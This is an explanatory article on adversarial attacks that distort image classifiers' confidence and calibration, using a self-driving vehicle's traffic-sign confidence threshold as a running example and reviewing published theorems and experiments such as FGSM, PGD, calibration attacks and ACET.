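# Adversarial manipulation of classifier confidence and calibration

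## Confidence, calibration and what an attacker can change

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a traffic-sign classifier takes a camera image and outputs "stop", "speed limit 20" or some other sign. Classifiers built on neural networks also output a probability for the answer they choose, called the classifier's confidence. Many safety designs depend on it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave two typical cases: a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic program should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low.

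Adversarial manipulation of confidence means deliberately changing the inputs, the data or the model so that the classifier's confidence is misleading. Early research on attacks dealt mostly with small changes to an image that make a classifier mistake one object for another. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, then showed that an attacker can make a network more confident in its errors than in its correct answers without changing any of those answers. An engineer using confidence as a safeguard therefore has to ask whether it still works when somebody has a reason to distort it.

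### A vehicle that slows down when unsure

Suppose a vehicle's camera feeds a traffic-sign classifier. The vehicle acts on the classifier's answer if the confidence is at least 0.95, the confidence threshold. Otherwise it rejects the answer and slows down, which is the fallback. This design follows ordinary advice, such as the recommendation in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that a vehicle slow down and move closer when its vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead.

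Before such a vehicle goes on the road, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, in which they identify possible failures, their causes and their consequences, estimate how likely and how serious each hazard is, and choose safeguards. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) did this for sign classifiers and scored the risk of each misreading as R = P × S, probability times severity. A 20 sign read as 70 scores high on severity because the vehicle may speed up, while a school crossing read as a cycle crossing scores low because both signs tell the driver to watch out. The usual method also includes the chance of detecting a failure before it does harm, but Gao and colleagues left this factor out because the classifier works in real time. The 0.95 threshold in effect puts it back. An analyst who relies on the threshold to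 reduce the risk score assumes that most misreadings will have low confidence and so will make the vehicle slow down rather than speed up.

Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, says that a safeguard must at minimum be effective, auditable and independent of the initiating event before an analyst may count it as a separate layer of protection. The confidence threshold is weak on independence, because the same network computes both the answer and the confidence from the same pixels. Fog on the lens may well spoil the answer and lower the confidence together, which is what the design needs, but a person who alters the sign can look for a change that spoils the answer and keeps the confidence high.

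A threshold can also be too high. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a sign detector that must find a sign in a minimum number of images before the system confirms it. The analysis treats this minimum as a safety-related parameter because, if it is too high, the system fails to confirm a real sign. The same reasoning applies to a confidence threshold such as 0.95, although that is a score rather than a count of images.

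### Confidence and calibration

A neural network classifier computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the confidence $\hat p$ is the largest of them:

$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

Scores of 5, 1 and 0 for three classes give a confidence of 0.976, enough for the vehicle to act. The formula does not use any information about how often the network is right. The outputs add up to 1 for any image, including one with no sign in it.

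Whether the number deserves to be read as a probability is a matter of calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A classifier has perfect calibration if, for every value $p$, its answers with confidence $p$ are right with frequency $p$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p$$

Here $\hat Y$ is the answer, $Y$ the true class, and the probability runs over the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody can check this equation exactly with a finite test set, so researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

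$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ the number of answers in all, acc the share of right answers in the bin and conf the average confidence there.

Suppose a bin holds ten answers, all given at confidence 0.9, and seven are right. The accuracy is 0.7, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. If those ten answers are the whole test set, the ECE is 0.2. If the test set also has ninety answers in bins with no gap, the ECE is 0.02. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.2 in both cases.

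Calibration errors can also cancel within a bin. A bin might hold 100 answers at confidence 0.9, 50 of them stop signs and 50 speed limits. If all the stop signs and 40 of the speed limits are right, the bin shows no gap, because underconfidence on stop signs offsets overconfidence on speed limits. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, add that the ECE is sensitive to bin size.

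The Brier score avoids bins. In the version that Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, use, it is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ of each answer and its correctness $c_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - \hat p_i)^2$$

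The ten answers above have a Brier score of 0.25. If the classifier had given them all a confidence of 0.7, the score would be 0.21, the lowest possible with a single confidence value. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the calibration gap. The remaining 0.21 arises because the classifier cannot distinguish its seven right answers from its three wrong ones, so a poor Brier score alone is not enough to determine whether calibration is at fault.

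Real classifiers can be overconfident or underconfident. In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deep network's confidence was much too high. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, the temperature, fitted on held-out data. However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models tend to be underconfident on data similar to their training data. In the vehicle, an overconfident classifier acts on too many wrong answers and an underconfident one slows down too often, even without an attacker.

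### From calibration to the error rate that matters

The hazard analyst mainly needs to know how often the vehicle acts on a wrong answer. Coverage is the share of inputs whose confidence passes the threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident answers are more often correct, also lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. Galil and El-Yaniv give an example for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset similar to CIFAR-100. The network misclassifies about 5% of images with no threshold, and about 0.5% of accepted images when the threshold admits only the 80% on which it is most confident.

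The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. Halving every confidence leaves the curve unchanged but ruins calibration. A classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to slow down. The vehicle needs a good ranking, and it also needs calibration because its threshold is fixed.

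Calibration limits selective risk. If answers with confidence $p$ are wrong with frequency $1-p$, then answers at 0.95 or above are wrong at most 5% of the time. If calibration is imperfect and a bin edge falls at the threshold, the selective risk on the test set is at most 0.05 + ECE/coverage. For example, an ECE of 0.02 at a coverage of 0.8 gives a limit of 0.075. The measured risk may be much lower, since many answers above the threshold can have confidence close to 1. Either way, the analyst can enter a number for P.

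Calibration is measured over a distribution of inputs, so it does not show whether the answer on any one input is correct. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) makes the same distinction between the accuracy of a single answer and classification accuracy, which is a frequency over a collection of inputs. A well-calibrated classifier that gives 10,000 answers at confidence 0.98 will be wrong about 200 times. An attacker who can steer the vehicle towards inputs like those 200 can make the classifier wrong on nearly every input it receives, while its average error rate over ordinary traffic hardly changes. If the attacker alters a single sign among 10,000, the expected calibration error (ECE) over all of them changes by at most 0.0002.

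Even without an attacker, the average holds only for the data distribution it was measured on. The National Academies point out that engineers calibrate for an assumed deployment distribution, and Gillis and Trappenberg call calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour on changed data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied temperature scaling, fitted on clean data, to classifiers of satellite images. On images corrupted by cloud, the correction did not help one model, whose ECE was 0.400 before it and 0.403 after. An attacker, unlike cloud, can search for the images on which a classifier does worst.

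### Who might attack, and how

The most studied attacker changes the input. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, use the standard formulation, in which the attacker replaces an input $x$ with $\tilde x$ subject to

$$\|\tilde x - x\| < \varepsilon$$

The bound ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a stated measure of size. If the measure is the largest change to any pixel, a budget of 8/255 means that no pixel may change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A calibration attack must also leave the predicted label unchanged. Calibration attacks include overconfidence attacks, which raise the confidence, and underconfidence attacks, which lower it.

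A digital attacker needs access to the image somewhere between the camera and the classifier, while a physical attacker needs only the sign and something like stickers. The pixel budget is a poor fit for physical attacks because a sticker changes a few pixels a great deal and has to work from many distances and angles.

Other attackers ignore the perturbation budget and choose unusual inputs. An attacker might put up a poster that resembles no sign in the training data, and the softmax function will still spread a total probability of 1 over the classifier's sign classes.

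An attacker can also tamper with the system before the vehicle is on the road. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes control of training data, model parameters and source code in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An attacker who controls some of the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that the attacker later adds to an input. The held-out data for temperature scaling are a smaller target, but corrupting them can change the confidence of every prediction. If the corruption raised the fitted temperature from 1 to 2, the confidence of 0.976 in the three-class example would fall to 0.82. The predicted class would stay the same, since dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, but the lower confidence would make the vehicle slow down.

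Finally, the attacker may own the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. It lowers the model's confidence for those applicants, labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a burdensome review. The lender can train the model to behave this way or report made-up confidence scores. A supplier of traffic-sign classifiers might instead inflate confidence so that its customers' vehicles seldom slow down.

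Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, while a black-box attacker can only send it queries or practise on a substitute model. Grey-box attackers fall in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks useful mainly as a worst-case test. For a mass-produced vehicle, the analyst should assume at least black-box access, because anyone can buy one and show it road signs.

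### Two different harms

What a change in confidence does to the vehicle depends on whether the answer is right.

| | Confidence moved to 0.95 or above | Confidence moved below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The vehicle acts on a misreading | The vehicle slows down, as designed |
| Right answer | The vehicle acts correctly | The vehicle slows down for no reason |

An attacker who raises a classifier's confidence in a wrong answer can get a dangerous error past the confidence threshold meant to stop it. For example, a classifier might misread a 20 speed limit sign as 70 with a confidence of 0.97, high enough to pass the threshold. The attacker does not need to cause the misreading, because every classifier makes some errors unaided, and raising its confidence in those is enough to remove the protection. In NIST's terms, this is an integrity violation.

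An attacker who lowers a classifier's confidence in correct answers can make the system less available. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that abstain when they cannot prove an answer robust, and pointed out that an adversary can trigger the fallback on purpose. The fallback then has to handle most inputs, though it may be expensive, need a human operator or give no answer at all. For the vehicle, slowing down at every sign is a nuisance in town and a collision risk on a motorway, so a hazard analysis has to include the effects of the fallback itself.

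Operators may be slow to notice either harm. Emde and colleagues observe that monitoring accuracy does not reveal an attack that leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Monitoring calibration creates another vulnerability, since an attacker who disrupts calibration enough may lead the operator to withdraw the model from service.

The designer also cannot remove both harms by moving the threshold. If it rises from 0.95 to 0.99, an attacker has to push the confidence of a wrong answer higher before the vehicle will act on it. But the attacker can then make the vehicle slow down by only slightly lowering the confidence of a correct answer at 0.995.

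## What can be proved about confidence when inputs are chosen by an adversary

Some limits on confidence are mathematical and hold however well the network is trained. The simplest applies when an attacker chooses which inputs the classifier receives but alters nothing.

### Choosing the inputs is enough

Calibration is an average over inputs, so an attacker can defeat it by submitting only inputs that the vehicle's classifier gets wrong with a confidence of at least 0.95. On those inputs, the selective risk is 100% and the ECE is at least 0.95, even though the network and the threshold have not changed. The same argument applies to any classifier that makes a confident error.

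Confident errors may be easy to find. Suppose the classifier accepts 80% of normal inputs and is wrong on 2% of those. Then 1.6% of normal inputs are confident errors, and an attacker who tries normal images at random needs about 63 attempts on average to find one. A digital attacker can resubmit that image repeatedly, but a physical attacker also has to reproduce the angle and the light, which is harder.

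To see what this does to the error rate, start from the standard definition of selective risk, which *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) gives as the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by the coverage. If a share $a$ of all inputs comes from the attacker, the selective risk becomes

$$R_{\text{mix}} = \frac{(1-a)\,c\,r + a\,c_a\,r_a}{(1-a)\,c + a\,c_a}$$

where $c$ and $r$ are the coverage and selective risk on normal inputs, and $c_a$ and $r_a$ are the same quantities on attacked ones. Take the classifier above, with $c = 0.8$ and $r = 0.02$, and let the attacker supply 1% of the inputs. The vehicle accepts 90% of these and is wrong on all of them. The numerator is 0.0158 + 0.009 = 0.0248, the denominator is 0.792 + 0.009 = 0.801, and the selective risk is about 3.1%.

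A fleet operator would see the error rate rise from 2% to 3.1%, which could be mistaken for an effect of bad weather. For a targeted vehicle, the error rate among accepted answers on attacked signs is 100%, and the chance that the vehicle acts on a misreading is 0.9 per attacked sign. An analyst who bases P on the fleet average is mostly averaging over vehicles that weren't attacked. The analyst also can't measure $a$ in advance, because the attacker chooses it. In this example, raising $a$ to 2.7% is enough to bring the overall selective risk to 5%.

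Statistical guarantees for confidence thresholds do not help when an attacker picks the inputs. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method, which sets a threshold on the largest softmax output so that the selective risk stays below a chosen level with high probability. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) points out that the standard setting for such methods assumes that test data follow the training distribution. Inputs picked by an attacker break that assumption.

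### Better rules for abstaining

A confidence threshold is only one way to decide when to abstain, and a better rule might resist hostile inputs. Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine how well any rule could do. In their model, $T$ inputs arrive one at a time. Some come from a fixed distribution, and an attacker can inject any number of others. The learner does not know which are which. For each input, it predicts or abstains, then sees the true label. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input came from the fixed distribution.

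If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, an earlier algorithm limits the expected number of errors over $T$ inputs to order $d^2 \log T$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set of candidate labelling rules is. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a learner without this knowledge can face errors of order $\sqrt{T}$ even when $d = 1$. In their proof, the adversary divides time into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, each with its own distribution of inputs, and makes only one block genuine. The inputs look the same whichever block is genuine, so the learner may reject genuine inputs if it abstains and may be wrong if it predicts. What it learns in one block doesn't help in the next. Either choice adds an average of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ errors per input, for a total of about $\sqrt{T}$.

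Yu and Blanchard (2026) show in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that, for a certain class of labelling rules and any α between 0 and 1, some attacker can force either at least $T^{\alpha}/32$ expected mistakes or at least $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ expected wrong abstentions over $T$ inputs. With a million inputs and α = 1/4, a learner must be ready to reject about 15,800 ordinary inputs to keep its expected mistakes below about one. The vehicle faces the same trade-off between acting on misreadings and slowing down for no reason.

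Both papers also prove that for many classes of labelling rules, errors grow more slowly than $T$, so the error rate tends to zero even if the attacker supplies half of the inputs. But these results require the true labels to follow a rule in a class the learner knows. They also require the learner to receive feedback. Yu and Blanchard's learner can work with labels for only the inputs on which it made a prediction, but a vehicle on the road usually gets no labels. Edelman and Goel's learner predicts only when a mistake would remove a guaranteed amount of the remaining uncertainty, and neither paper's algorithms threshold a softmax output.

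### Why confidence approaches 1 far from the training data

An attacker can also choose inputs unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, have high confidence on such inputs, where one would hope for low confidence.

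A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For all inputs that make the same units positive, the network is a single affine map (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one affine map in each.

Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't come back to it. As there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on the logit of class $k$ is

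$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and the constant for class $k$ in that region. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. Its softmax output is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*}\exp\bigl(\alpha\,\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\,x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}\bigr)}$$

Every $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x\rangle$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows and the confidence tends to 1.

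Suppose the constants are zero and an input gives the scores 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The confidence is 0.44, and the vehicle slows down. Multiplying the input by 10 gives the scores 5, 1 and 0 and raises the confidence to 0.976. Multiplying the original input by 20 raises it to 0.9996, even though neither change makes the input look more like a stop sign.

The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in the same region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because they can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it. The result holds for "almost any" $x$ because two classes can tie for the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$, but only on a set of inputs with probability zero.

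Temperature scaling does not remove the problem. With a temperature of 2, the attacker in the example has to multiply the input by 40 instead of 20. A confidence threshold does not help either, because the confidence eventually exceeds any value below 1. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the analysis to a number of uncertainty measures that combine several ReLU networks, and finds the same weakness.

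In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so far from the data all logits are close to zero and the confidence is close to $1/K$. For 43 kinds of traffic sign that would be 2.3%, and the vehicle would slow down. Hein and colleagues also proved that confidence falls in this way, and concluded that a ReLU network would need a different architecture to have the same property.

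Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) stress in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem concerns ReLU, and that extending it to smooth activation functions takes a separate argument. When they measured a trained network that used one such function, GELU, its output diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit is nearly zero for large negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. The experiment concerned extrapolation rather than confidence, so it suggests but does not prove that GELU classifiers share the problem.

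### Real images and a partial remedy

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. But this limit gave almost no protection to the four standard models they tested, which were for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They multiplied images of random noise until the model's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of between 1.5 for MNIST and 28.1 for SVHN. After they projected the results back into the permitted range of pixel values, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

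Their remedy, adversarial confidence enhanced training or ACET, teaches a network to have low confidence on noise. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary images with their labels. The other half consists of noise images $Z$, which the researchers made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, and then smoothing the result. For each noise image, the training algorithm searches nearby for the image $u$ with the highest confidence and pushes that confidence down. The quantity to minimise is

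$$\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr]}_{\text{ordinary images}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\operatorname{mean}_{Z}\bigl[\log \hat p_{\text{worst}}(Z)\bigr]}_{\text{noise images}}$$

Here $p_y(x)$ is the softmax output for the true class $y$ of a training image $x$, so the first term is the usual training loss. In the second term, λ is a weight and $\hat p_{\text{worst}}(Z)$ is the highest confidence that the search finds without changing any pixel of $Z$ by more than 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. For comparison, Hein and colleagues also trained models with CEDA, a simpler method that lowers confidence on the noise images without the search. The table gives the average confidence of the three CIFAR-10 models.

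| Input | Standard model | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Test images altered by an attacker | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. The CEDA model reached it on plain noise, but an attacker who searched around the noise images raised its confidence to 0.985. The ACET model's confidence stayed low under the same search, even though the attack took 200 steps and training had used only 40. ACET did not reduce accuracy; its test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for the standard model.

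The gains were smaller on inputs that resemble the training data. ACET made no difference on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show different kinds of objects. It lowered the average confidence on test images altered by an attacker to 0.633, but confidence still separated these from ordinary test images hardly better than chance (an area under the ROC curve of 0.512, compared with 0.5 for random guessing). Training of this kind might let the vehicle handle a poster of abstract patterns, but there is much less reason to expect it to work on an altered speed limit sign.

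ACET networks are also ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. After projection into the permitted range, the house-number model still assigned confidence above 95% to 50.2% of the noise images, compared with 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 model and none for the other two.

### The worst calibration error with the labels unchanged

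A calibration attack must leave the predicted labels unchanged, which limits how high it can push the ECE. Obadinma and colleagues showed that for a classifier with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, the upper bound on the ECE is $1 - q/K$.

Consider each answer separately. A wrong answer has correctness 0, and the attacker can raise its confidence to at most 1, so the largest possible gap between confidence and correctness is 1. A right answer has correctness 1, and here the attacker wants the lowest confidence possible. The largest of $K$ numbers that add up to 1 cannot be smaller than $1/K$, so the gap is at most $1 - 1/K$. Averaging within bins can only cancel gaps and never enlarge them. The ECE is therefore at most the average gap over all answers:

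$$\mathrm{ECE} \le (1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}$$

An attacker can get arbitrarily close to this value by pushing the confidence of all wrong answers towards 1 and of all right answers towards $1/K$, so that right and wrong answers fall into separate bins. At exactly $1/K$, all the classes would tie and the label would be undetermined.

One of Obadinma and colleagues' CIFAR-100 models has an accuracy of 0.881 over 100 classes, so the ceiling on its ECE is 1 − 0.00881, or about 0.991. For their traffic-sign model, with an accuracy of 0.972 and 43 classes, the ceiling is 0.977. High accuracy offers almost no protection, since even a classifier that is always right can have an ECE of up to $1 - 1/K$. The formula does not include the perturbation budget, so it gives the worst conceivable ECE rather than what a real attacker can achieve. In experiments with a limited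 number of steps, the CIFAR-100 model's ECE reached 0.606.

If an attacker reached the ceiling, the vehicle would act on every sign it misread and slow down for every sign it read correctly. With an accuracy of 0.881, coverage would fall to 11.9% and selective risk would be 100%.

An attacker can cause the same reversal while hardly changing the ECE. Suppose the attacker moves every right answer to a confidence of 0.949 and every wrong answer to 0.951. The vehicle's threshold is 0.95, so it again accepts only the wrong answers. But Obadinma and colleagues compute the ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and all these answers fall into the top bin, from 0.933 to 1. The average confidence there is 0.949 and the accuracy is 0.881, which gives an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.052 before the attack. An operator who monitors only the ECE could easily miss the reversal.

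### Rejecting attacked inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

Many attacks do change the label, and the designer then hopes that the confidence will at least drop below the threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that noticing that something is wrong with an image is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly, although it seems easier.

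In this result, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input, such as the vehicle's classifier with its 0.95 threshold. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Tramèr's theorem states that any such detector can be converted into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share of images.

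The new classifier first runs the detector on a possibly altered image. If the detector returns a label, the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within a distance of ε/2 from it for any image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

Let $x$ be an original image on which the detector is robust, and let $\hat x$ be an altered version at a distance of at most ε/2. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label it gives is correct. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but $x'$ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from $x$. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is also correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that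 can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of a point it labels differently. Allowing a classifier to reject inputs therefore increases the perturbation size it can withstand by about a factor of two.

The theorem gives the analyst a way to check a supplier's claims. If a supplier reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier with a confidence threshold is robust on 90% of images at a budget of 8/255, the theorem implies that a classifier with no threshold can be robust on 90% at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known result at 4/255 without extra training data was about 79%, so the supplier's claim would imply a large improvement on it. The definition of robustness also counts rejecting an unaltered image as a failure. A classifier that accepts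 80% of normal inputs and misclassifies 2% of those therefore can't be robust on more than 78.4% of inputs, however well it resists attack.

Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied robust classifiers far better than any known. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%. These results were mainly due to weak testing, because most developers had tried a fixed set of attacks and had not let the attacker adapt to the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already examined ten detection methods and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than people had thought.

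An important weakness of the reduction is that the classifier it constructs is inefficient. The classifier has to search for an accepted image nearby, an optimisation problem that is intractable for a deep network. Someone could therefore believe that a good detector exists and still doubt that anyone will build an equally good practical classifier. Tramèr replies that the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data rather than of computing power. This last claim is a judgement about the field and not part of the proof. Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed, fit the pattern closely. The best certified detector was robust on 37% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and a certified classifier was robust on 39% at 4/255.

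The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. Stickers are usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they cover, and that measure doesn't obey it. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether rejection is easier than classification for sticker attacks, which matter most for the vehicle.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that for every classification task that is learnable with modest resources, at least one of two things exists. One is an attack with computing budget $S$ that fools every defender whose budget is well below $\sqrt{S}$, while the defender flags the attacked inputs about as often as natural ones. The other is a defence with budget $S$ that works against every attacker whose budget is well below $\sqrt{S}$. They also used public-key encryption to construct a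 task for which the attack exists, so for some tasks no rule for rejecting inputs can work if the defender's budget is well below $\sqrt{S}$.

Nobody has shown which case applies to traffic signs. Even if the defence exists, it may be of little use to a vehicle, which has to decide about one sign at a time. The defence only has to ensure that an attacker either fails to cause many errors in a batch of inputs or changes how often the defender flags inputs in that batch. For one choice of constants, the defence still meets this requirement when the attacker causes errors on more than a quarter of the batch, as long as the flag rate shifts by at least 0.00005.

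## Experiments that produce confident wrong answers

In theory an attacker can do great damage, and experiments show how much of it is easy to achieve. In most of these experiments, a white-box, digital attacker starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and searches for a small change that makes the answer wrong. Whether a confidence threshold stops the error depends largely on whether the attacker searched for any wrong answer or for a confident one.

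### A single step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $J$, usually $-\log p_y$ for the true class $y$. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image $x$ to increase the loss:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

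The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves by the full perturbation budget, ε.

Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. If the score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values and the weights have average size $m$, moving every pixel by ε in the right direction changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score changes by 10.5. Random changes of the same size would typically change it by only about 0.03, because they mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

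The best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, trained on the thousand-class photograph collection ImageNet, classified it correctly with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, so a confidence threshold of 95% would have rejected the correct answer and accepted the wrong one.

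FGSM also caused confident errors on most test images in two other datasets, besides the panda example. With an ε of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. More than half of those errors must have had a confidence above 95%, because otherwise the average would be at most 97.5%. On CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.1 led to an error rate of 87.15%, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong answers.

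A radial basis function network, whose confidence falls as inputs get further from the training data, did much better. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A low confidence threshold would have caught most of the errors. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions they tried that resisted attack also had high error on their training data.

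### Repeating the step

The gradient changes as the image changes, so a single step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Bigl(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps the image within the budget by returning any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to exactly ε away. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel can reach its limit in four steps and still move back later if the gradient changes sign. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and run the search several times.

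Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much PGD's results depend on its starting point. For a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated altered images with higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

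### Why a threshold can look like a good defence

Many early attacks searched for the smallest change that makes the answer wrong. DeepFool, for example, treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest boundary between two classes and stops once the label changes. At the boundary, two classes tie for the largest logit, so their softmax outputs are equal and neither can exceed 0.5. The confidence is hardly higher just beyond the boundary.

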